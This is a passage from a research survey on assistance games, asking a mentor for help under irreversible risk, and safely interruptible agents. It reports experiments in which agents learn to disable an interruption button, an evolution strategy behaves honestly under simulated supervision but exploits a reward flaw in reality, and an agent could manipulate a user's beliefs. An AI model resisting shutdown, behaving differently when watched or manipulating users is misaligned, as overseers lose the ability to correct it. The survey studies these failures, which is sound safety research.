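bits of information about which arm is best, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The proof treats the agent's pull as a guess based on her suggestions and applies Fano's inequality, which limits how often a guess can be right given the information behind it. With 16 arms and an error rate of 5%, she must convey at least 2.8 of the 4 bits that identify the best arm. With two arms the bound is never positive, because the proof rounds one term up to a full bit. Keeping the exact term gives a minimum of 0.53 bits for an error rate of 10%.

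She can't convey what she hasn't learned, so the agent must also make sure that she tries each arm often enough.

### Experiments with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist simulated humans over 50 rounds with four arms that paid 0 or 1. They tested five learning strategies. An *ε-greedy* human suggests the arm with the best average so far, except for an occasional random choice. With *Thompson sampling*, she suggests each arm as often as she thinks it likely to be the best. The *upper credible limit* rule, a model of how people behave in bandit tasks, favours arms that might turn out to be very good. The other two were win-stay-lose-shift and the Gittins index. The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward:

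| Human's strategy | Agent models her strategy correctly | Agent assumes she knows what she wants but is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the agent had the correct model of how the human learns, it helped every learner except the one using the Gittins index, who was already close to optimal. She did slightly worse with the agent because its training was imperfect; it could have matched her results by copying her choices. With assistance, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. When the agent treated learning as noise, four of the five learners would have done better without it.

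An agent can also do harm if it has the wrong model of how she learns. An agent trained to help a Gittins-index learner reduced the reward of four of the five learners. But one trained to help the ε-greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners, so an agent may not need to know exactly how a person learns.

In another version, the agent either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one, and it sees her choice only if it lets her act. The trained agent typically went through three phases. It first pulled various arms so that she could learn their rewards. Then it let her choose so that it could see what she had learned. Finally, it pulled the arm she seemed to like best. When she knew the rewards from the start, the agent skipped the first phase, so when it should take over depends on what she already knows.

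### Learning only by watching

An agent that can't act faces the *inverse bandit* problem of inferring the rewards from a learner's choices alone. Chan and colleagues tested this inference with five choices from each simulated human. For three of the five learning strategies, an agent that treated her choices as noisy, and ignored that she was learning, ended up with a worse estimate of the rewards than it had before watching her.

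In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that a learner's exploration can reveal both which arm is best and how much worse the others are, because how long she keeps trying an arm depends on how bad it is. They prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) for an arm she is expected to pull n times, so observers learn less about the differences when she explores little. Some kinds of exploration don't reveal the size of the differences at all. For example, someone who tries hotels at random for a fixed period and then settles on her favourite shows only which one she prefers.

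*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) extends the question to tasks in which actions have lasting effects. If all we know about a learner is that her average regret approaches zero, her choices may reveal no more than her best option. Someone who always orders the same dish may hate the others or like them all equally. The agent can learn more if her choices approach those of a noisily rational human, because she then keeps choosing each option at a rate that reflects its value.

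Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to infer the learner's current beliefs about the arms, which may be wrong. Their method works only while she divides her choices among several arms. Once she almost always picks one, a tiny error in estimating her choice probabilities causes a large error in the inferred beliefs. Her early choices therefore reveal the most about her beliefs, but her beliefs are also least reliable at that stage.

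### What an early override reveals

The same problem arises when the agent proposes an action and the human overrides it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one option at a time to a user, who accepts or rejects it. Only she sees the rewards, and she rejects an option when her experience makes another look clearly better. For a typical user in the model, the system needs about 1/δ recommendations to find her best option with an error probability of at most δ, compared with about log(1/δ) if it saw the rewards. Reducing the error probability from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations, whereas it would take about twice as many if the system saw the rewards.

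Their solution is to give her experience first. The system keeps recommending options she is likely to accept, and an early rejection removes an option only temporarily. Once she has accepted enough recommendations, the system permanently drops an option the first time she rejects it. In simulations with 20 options and a target error of 5%, this method found the best option in all 1,000 cases. A standard algorithm that treated her answers as accurate found it in 96.5% of cases and needed about 30% more recommendations.

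Alice's override is stronger evidence that an option doesn't suit her when she has more experience of it, as a hypothetical example shows. Rob proposes a new hotel, where a good stay is worth 1 to Alice and a bad one −1. A stay at her usual hotel is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that the new hotel suits her. If it does, 70% of stays there are good, and if it doesn't, 30% are. Alice overrides Rob if more of her past stays there have been bad than good. If she has stayed there once, the chance that the hotel suits her is 30% after an override. If her employer has already sent her there nine times, the chance is only 10%, and after 25 times it is 2%.

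After one bad stay, another has an expected value of −0.16. But if the next stay goes well, she will be willing to return and may discover that the hotel suits her. If Rob books the hotel once more against her wishes and then follows her suggestions, the expected gain is positive when she has at least seven trips left, including that one.

This gives Rob only a weak reason to ignore Alice. The calculation assumes that Rob knows how she learns, that a bad stay does little harm, and that she objects only because of her own stay. If she objects because she has heard that the hotel has no fire exits, the calculation does not apply. The model also leaves out a better option, which is for Rob to explain why a second stay is worthwhile and let her decide. If Alice thinks ahead, she would agree to the second stay.

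Experiments with people suggest that advice can work without an override, though not always immediately. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play a six-armed bandit for 30 rounds with suggestions from different algorithms. The players switched to the suggested arm immediately only about 4% of the time, but the suggestions affected their later choices. They took an average of 5.4 rounds to choose an arm that the best algorithm would have suggested when they had no help, and fewer than two with its help. People tended to do best with an algorithm that explored as they did, so a better algorithm did not always make a better team.

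Asking her what she wants may not help if she has no preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every one of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Examples then enabled people to state a preference in 85% of cases, and explanations did so in 75%. The researchers also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who were still forming their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when given the user's full preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation with a user who had not yet formed them, the model and user together chose the right item only 28% of the time. The models could find suitable items but did too little to help users discover what they wanted.

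### Preferences that change

In all these models, the human's true preferences stay the same while she learns about them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, instead let her preferences change from round to round. The human always knows her current preferences, but the agent sees only her actions and the shared reward. If the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, the pair can learn to get, on average, at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have got. Guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also prove basic limits on what the pair can learn if her preferences respond to earlier rounds.

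A further problem arises when the agent can change the human's preferences. In the assistive bandit, the agent's exploration can only reveal what she already likes. If trying something changes what she likes, exploration may create the preference that the agent later satisfies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose agent can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first round at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later round at +100. An agent that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives in each round will therefore convert him if the task lasts at least three rounds, and his later choices would seem to confirm that this was right.

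Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would rule this out if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the agent would work to keep him one. Such a rule could also lock in the least informed choices of someone who is still learning. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. One of their own proposals lets the agent act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. That would prevent the agent from acting at all in Bob's case.

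## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that helps Alice find out which hotels she likes has to book some that she will dislike. She has a bad night at each of these, but better bookings on later trips make up for it. Guarantees for bandit algorithms nearly always depend on being able to recover from mistakes in this way, because the algorithms learn how good an option is by trying it. If one option does permanent harm, an algorithm that tries every option will eventually do that harm.

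### One fatal arm

Suppose an agent runs a machine for 1,000 rounds. The usual setting yields 0.5 per round. A new setting either yields 1 per round or destroys the machine on first use, after which every round yields 0. The agent can't learn anything about the new setting by running the usual one.

If the bad version of the new setting yielded 0 only while in use, the agent could try the new setting in the first round and then keep whichever setting was better. Its regret would be at most 0.5, however long the machine ran.

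In the destructive version, suppose the agent first tries the new setting in round t. If the setting is good, the agent has missed 0.5 in each of the t − 1 earlier rounds. If it is destructive, the agent loses 0.5 in round t and in every later round. The two losses add up to 500 for every t, and also if the agent never tries the new setting. Regret is therefore at least 250 in one of the two cases, and choosing t at random doesn't lower this bound. Over a million rounds the bound is 250,000, so the average regret per round doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows. The supervisor of a doubtful agent could learn from one bad round and then shut the agent down, but here a shutdown after the first bad round would come too late to prevent the later losses.

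*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state like the destroyed machine a *trap*. Once an agent enters a trap, its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) studies a controller that must stay safe while it is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. Until it commits to one, it must keep a safe way to continue in case the other is true. The "recoverable value" is the most it can earn under this constraint, which for the machine is 500 out of a possible 1,000.

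Researchers usually avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from every state, or that someone resets it at intervals. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has destroyed its machine then counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from that point.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are sure to approach optimal performance, in this forgiving sense, in any environment with computable probabilities. They show that unless near-maximal rewards are attainable forever, such an agent must keep trying everything. With probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer has any real chance of causing its own destruction.

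### Knowledge from somewhere else

An agent can't safely learn that an action is fatal by trying it, so it has to get that knowledge from elsewhere. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent starts with a policy known to be safe and falls back on it whenever its own plan might be unsafe. Kosoy instead lets the agent hand a decision to a human advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best long-run action.

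Kosoy's agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Because the advisor never does anything fatal, any action she might take is safe, and the agent can outperform her by choosing the best of these actions. Even an advisor who picked at random among the safe actions would be good enough.

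If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its regret rises only eightfold and the bound on the number of delegations doubles. The proof applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor explore on its behalf and is more likely to defer to her when it expects to learn more. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring to her. But it has to update its beliefs over a vast range of possible environments, which is rarely feasible.

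### The chance of getting through every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents a model that does not require such beliefs. In each round, the agent sees an input that describes its situation, and either acts on its own or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what she would do and the agent copies her. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

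The agent tries to maximise the *product* of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every round. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has an average payoff of 0.999, but only a 37% chance of getting through them all. To have a 99% chance, it must keep its risk per round to about 1 in 100,000.

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's. Ordinary online learning requires only that the average regret per round approach zero. Plaut and colleagues require that both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

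The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, and it needs some way to apply her answers to new situations. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a there. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

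for some constant L. They call this *local generalization*. If the mentor brakes for an obstacle 40 metres away, braking at 41 metres is almost as safe as whatever she would do there.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly certain to cause it. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

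In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into equal sections, and a separate coin toss determines which action is perfectly safe in each. The other action is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section and falling to zero at the edges. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about the others, and the agent can only guess in any section where it has never asked for help.

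The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose L is 1 and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. With about 31,600 sections, it never asks about 97% of them and takes the dangerous action nearly half the time. Each mistake adds a risk of only about 1 in 126,000 on average, but the agent makes almost half a million of them, so its chance of getting through all the rounds safely is about 2%. With only 500 sections, it could ask about every one. With a million sections, the mistakes would be so mild that it would get through safely about 88% of the time.

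### Acting in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones

The agent fails on the sections because the mentor's policy could follow any pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that her policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. Either of two conditions is enough.

One condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which means that a learner who hears the right answer after every guess can keep its mistakes below a fixed number, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The other condition is that the policy class has a finite *VC dimension* and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can give every combination of answers.

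Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, which the agent doesn't know. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1, because none of them brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always put the next obstacle in the range of distances where the agent is still unsure. When the obstacles' distances are spread out, few fall in that range once it is narrow.

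The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent draws up a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives them equal weight.
2. In each round, with a small probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and considers the action that this policy proposes.
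4. It looks through the unfamiliar situations it has asked about for one in which the mentor took that same action. If the closest is within a set distance of the present situation, the agent takes the action.
5. If not, it asks the mentor, copies her and remembers the case.

Familiarity therefore depends on the action as well as the situation. A car that has often seen its mentor drive straight through a certain kind of crossing, but never swerve there, will ask for help before swerving.

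The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the risk each mistake adds. Suppose a single number describes each situation and L is 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes, each of which adds a risk of at most T^(−2/3). In a million rounds, it makes about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total regret of about 1%. It asks for help about 100,000 times, or in one of every ten rounds. In a billion rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but total regret falls to about 0.1% and it asks in only about 3% of rounds.

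If a situation takes n numbers to describe, regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. These rates require the agent to know T at the start, because T determines how closely a new situation must resemble an earlier one for the agent to act without asking. A longer run requires a closer resemblance from the first round.

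### Actions with lasting effects

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent can also earn a high reward when its actions affect the situations it faces later, nobody resets it and it cannot return from some states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can.

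Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every round and the agent's leads to one that gives 0, the agent's regret over T rounds is T − 1, even if it does as well as possible in the bad state.

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. Suppose a learner that receives the right action after every round makes at most 5 mistakes, and the agent runs for a million rounds.

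1. *From constant feedback to occasional questions.* The agent asks at random in about 100,000 rounds and learns only from those. Because it hears the right action a tenth as often, the bound on its expected mistakes becomes ten times as large, or 50.
2. *From few mistakes to little danger.* The agent adds the check for familiar situations. If L is 1 and the distance limit is 0.001, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001, or 0.05 in total. This check costs some further questions.
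3. *From little danger to high reward.* The algorithm stays the same. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the figure from the second reduction, or about 50,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is an average loss of at most 0.05 per round.

The last reduction is surprising because avoiding disaster in an environment doesn't usually bring a high reward there. It works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs for which the "catastrophe" is failing to reach some group of states that the mentor would reach. An agent that avoids all such failures nearly as well as the mentor must visit mostly the same states as she does, and it mostly takes the same actions there.

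This agent is therefore guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's could outperform a cautious but mediocre advisor. In exchange, this agent can handle infinitely many states, which matters because an agent in the real world will rarely encounter exactly the same situation twice.

The average regret and the share of rounds with a question both shrink roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). This is very slow unless n is small, as the leading term shows:

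| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of rounds with a question, in a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The agent asks so often because its questions must cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting it with a set of recorded examples, which would make many of these questions unnecessary.

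### When there is nobody to ask

Providing a mentor for every agent becomes less realistic as the number of agents grows. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that can only *commit* or *abstain* in each round. Committing means following a policy the agent learned earlier, which yields at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount. Abstaining always yields 0. The agent sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

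The policy works well at the origin, which represents the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent therefore can't lose much near the origin, but a distant input could lead to a catastrophic loss.

Liaw and Plaut first show that some caution is necessary. If the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin, then for some reward function, an agent that commits in the first round whatever the input has infinite expected regret. But caution is not always enough. If all inputs lie at distance T, committing even once risks a loss of about LT, and never committing might miss a reward of T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero.

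The algorithm defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)). Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it commits in each cube until its results there show that committing is harmful on average, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube. It then abstains in that cube permanently. With a million rounds, n = 1 and L = 1, the region has a radius of about 14 and each cube is an interval of length 0.01. A single commitment can then lose at most about 14.

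If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the price of learning inside the region, and the second is what the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. Average regret approaches zero for any fixed distribution, but sometimes very slowly. If the probability of a distance of at least R is 1/R, the agent still abstains in 7% of a million rounds because the input is too far away, and in nearly 4% of a trillion.

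The first term is also large. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most T, but with n = 1 and all constants equal to 1, including L and σ, the first term falls below T only after about 520 million rounds. The result shows that safe learning without a mentor is possible in principle, but the guarantee is weak for short runs.

A longer run makes this agent bolder because the trusted region grows with T, whereas it made the agent with a mentor more careful. The results differ because the two models treat different mistakes as irreparable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any given loss, so their model covers mistakes that cause very large losses but not the permanent loss of a machine. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) also gives the agent no feedback when it abstains, but its errors are ordinary wrong predictions.

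Abstaining must also be safe in every situation. This assumption is reasonable for a program that recommends a treatment, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

### The mentor, the measure of similarity and the agent

The guarantees for an agent with a mentor depend on how safe the mentor is. If she avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 in each round, she has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and an agent with no regret does equally badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for it. The mentor must also answer each question before the agent acts, and answer the hundred-thousandth as carefully as the first. The model doesn't penalize the agent for each question, although it limits how many the agent asks.

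The agent does not need to know L or explicitly describe what makes situations similar, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. This measure of distance must reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based only on size will treat a dangerous spot as familiar. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains a major open problem. No algorithm can succeed without local generalization, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn, because a single departure from her policy could then be fatal.

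An agent must also ask when the algorithm requires it, and current language models often fail to ask when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed for their tasks. Frontier models passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for the missing information. Training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for well-chosen questions, improved both its questions and its task results, so models can learn this skill. *DelegationBench* (2026) used 156 invented scenarios to test when agents check with the user before acting. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was only judging a proposed action, so an agent's stated view of when it should ask is weak evidence that it will.

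The algorithms above learn from the mentor while they act. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for a harder case, in which the agent has no access to the expert during training but must decide in new environments when to hand over control.

### A different reason to ask

Rob asks Alice about a hotel because the hotel's value depends on what she wants. A surgical robot asks a surgeon for help because it lacks her knowledge of which cut is safe, not because it doubts whose goals count. It would have reason to ask even if it were certain of its objective.

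This protects against some failures that undermine the off-switch game. Carey's agent with the sign error ignored the human because it was sure that the risky action was good. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm never estimates how good an action is, so a wrong sign in a reward function can't stop it from asking for help. However, an error in its measure of similarity can make it act without asking, and the mentor can't interrupt because in this model she speaks only when asked.

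In the off-switch game, an agent that has learned enough about the human stops deferring, which is a worry if it has learned the wrong thing. Here, one of the two aims is for the agent to need the mentor less and less. But the agent still checks for unfamiliar situations, so it goes back to asking when its surroundings change, provided it notices the change.

An agent may learn a goal that works in training but makes it act wrongly in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralization. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, reports that letting an agent ask for help when it is uncertain mostly mitigates the problem, though the methods tried so far have substantial weaknesses. Asking helps only if the agent is uncertain in the situations where its goal is wrong.

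None of these results gives an agent with its own goals a reason to follow the algorithm. In the off-switch game, the agent defers because deferring serves its objective, but here the designers program it to ask. An agent with a different objective might ask only when the answer helped it pursue that objective.

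## Interruptions that do not distort what an agent learns

A human with a stop button can step in at any time, and an agent that learns by trial and error may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the trip outside, outdoor work brings 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The human only meant to get it out of the rain, and the designers still consider the outdoor work more important.

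A robot could learn to disable the button in the same way. In some earlier proposals, the agent receives compensating reward for being stopped, an approach called utility indifference. Orseau and Armstrong instead change how the agent learns. They assume that its reward function is correct and that only the interruptions distort its learning.

### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The designers choose a rule I, which gives the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, and an interruption policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The *interruption operator* combines these with the agent's own policy π, so that the agent takes action a with probability

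θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a).

Here π_INT is the interruption policy and θ is the probability that the agent obeys when someone presses the button. If θ were always 1 and the human stopped the robot on every trip outside, the robot would never learn what outdoor work is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with θ below 1 and let it rise towards 1. In one of their schedules, θ is 1 − c/√n on the nth visit to a situation, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot has a 10% chance of ignoring a press on the hundredth visit and a 1% chance on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but slows learning.

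An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every such rule and interruption policy, some schedule with θ rising to 1 lets it learn to act as well as the best policy would if there were no further interruptions. As in the work of Cohen and colleagues, the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. The proofs for the learning algorithms below also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. This is a serious restriction, because people most need a stop button when a mistake would be irreversible, and in those cases the agent should never ignore it.

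### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then continuing. After each step, Q-learning updates the table by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

and Sarsa by

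Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a″)].

In both rules, r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action a′ in the next state. Sarsa uses the value of a″, the action the agent actually takes there, even if the human forced that action.

An example adapted from Orseau and Armstrong shows the effect. At the warehouse door, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or go out to the yard for a reward of 1. In the yard, it can work for a reward of 1 or stand still for a reward of 0, and either action returns it to the door. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, going out is worth 2 and sorting is worth 1.9 at the door, while working is worth 2 and standing still is worth 1 in the yard.

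Now the robot goes out and the human makes it stand still. Q-learning computes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the value of going out does not change. Sarsa computes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers the value of going out from 2 to 1.95, and after three stops in a row the value is about 1.86, less than that of sorting. The long-run values are:

| Share of yard visits on which the human stops the robot | Q-learning: go out | Q-learning: sort | Sarsa: go out | Sarsa: sort |
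|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| half | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| nearly all | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.80 |

A robot using Sarsa gives up outdoor work once the human stops it on more than 30% of its visits to the yard, but one using Q-learning never does, provided it still tries every action in every state often enough. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in general and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by drawing a″ from the agent's own policy, even when the human has forced a different action. The resulting algorithm, Safe Sarsa, ends up with the same values as Q-learning.

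A safely interruptible robot may earn less than it could. If the human stops it on half of its visits to the yard, always going out earns a total of 1.67, while sorting would earn 1.8. Going out anyway is reasonable if the rain will soon end or if the rewards understate how much the boxes matter. But if it rains forever, the robot will keep going out and someone will have to keep carrying it in.

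### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on two algorithms that were recent at the time. A simulated robot had to cross a small grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 per step. Its path crossed a tile where, half the time, an interruption held the robot in place until the episode ended. The robot could disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

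A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from the rewards that its current policy earns, learned to take the detour and press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But Leike and colleagues first had to change the program so that Rainbow learned from the action the robot carried out, not the one it had proposed. Recording the proposed action would also distort Q-learning in the warehouse. If the record showed "work" whenever the human made the robot stand still, Q-learning would attribute the lost reward to work, and its estimated value of going out would fall to 1.70, as with Sarsa.

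Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about another one ("off-policy"). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not explain it, because Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. How an algorithm responds to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run. An algorithm that simply searches for the policy with the highest total reward adapts to interruptions, because they affect that total.

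In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it do a real task. The agent can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the real task, honest work earns a reward of 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. If the agent exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, and the supervisor caught it every time. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for high-reward policies, learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here, even though it earns less, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

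But ignoring interruptions has a drawback. Another gridworld contains a flask of whisky that gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because it plans as if it will always carry out its own choices. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, some algorithms left the off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both.

### An agent that doesn't care about the switch

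A safely interruptible agent does not learn to avoid interruptions, but it also has no reason to preserve them. Rainbow left the button alone because pressing it meant a detour. If the button had been on the shortest route to the goal, an agent that ignored interruptions would have pressed it on the way. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent keeps the switch working because it expects the human's decision to be useful.

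The guarantee also covers only what the agent learns in the long run. It doesn't limit what the agent does before then, or what it does if it already knows about the switch and has another reason to disable it. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) therefore treats the property as only one part of corrigibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the word more broadly and requires that an agent be unable to tamper with the means of stopping it. It advises developers to build those means outside the agent's reasoning loop, which would protect the switch even from an agent that doesn't care about it.

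Orseau and Armstrong construct an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and prove that it can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over time. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently capable learner will resist being switched off.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If an owner stops a robot at six every evening, the robot should not resist, but it should put its tools away just before then. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it again has no reason to put them away early.

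### Several learners

When several agents learn together, one can learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, although nobody has ever interrupted it. If Adam later needs to brake on a snowy road, he will be afraid to do so.

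The original definition of safe interruptibility compares an agent with the best policy. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of individual learning updates. Given the current state, actions and Q-values, the probability of each update must not depend on how often humans interrupt the agents. The agents must also keep trying every combination of actions in every state.

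Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The second agent currently prefers 0 and plays it 95% of the time, so the first agent's average reward for playing 0 is 0.95. If a human forces the second agent to play 1 in 80% of rounds, it plays 0 in only 19% of rounds, and the first agent's average reward for playing 0 falls to 0.19. An agent that sees only its own actions cannot tell why the reward fell, so its learning depends on the interruptions even if it uses Q-learning. An agent that sees both actions can learn that matching gives a reward of 1 and not matching gives 0, which remains true however often the human interrupts.

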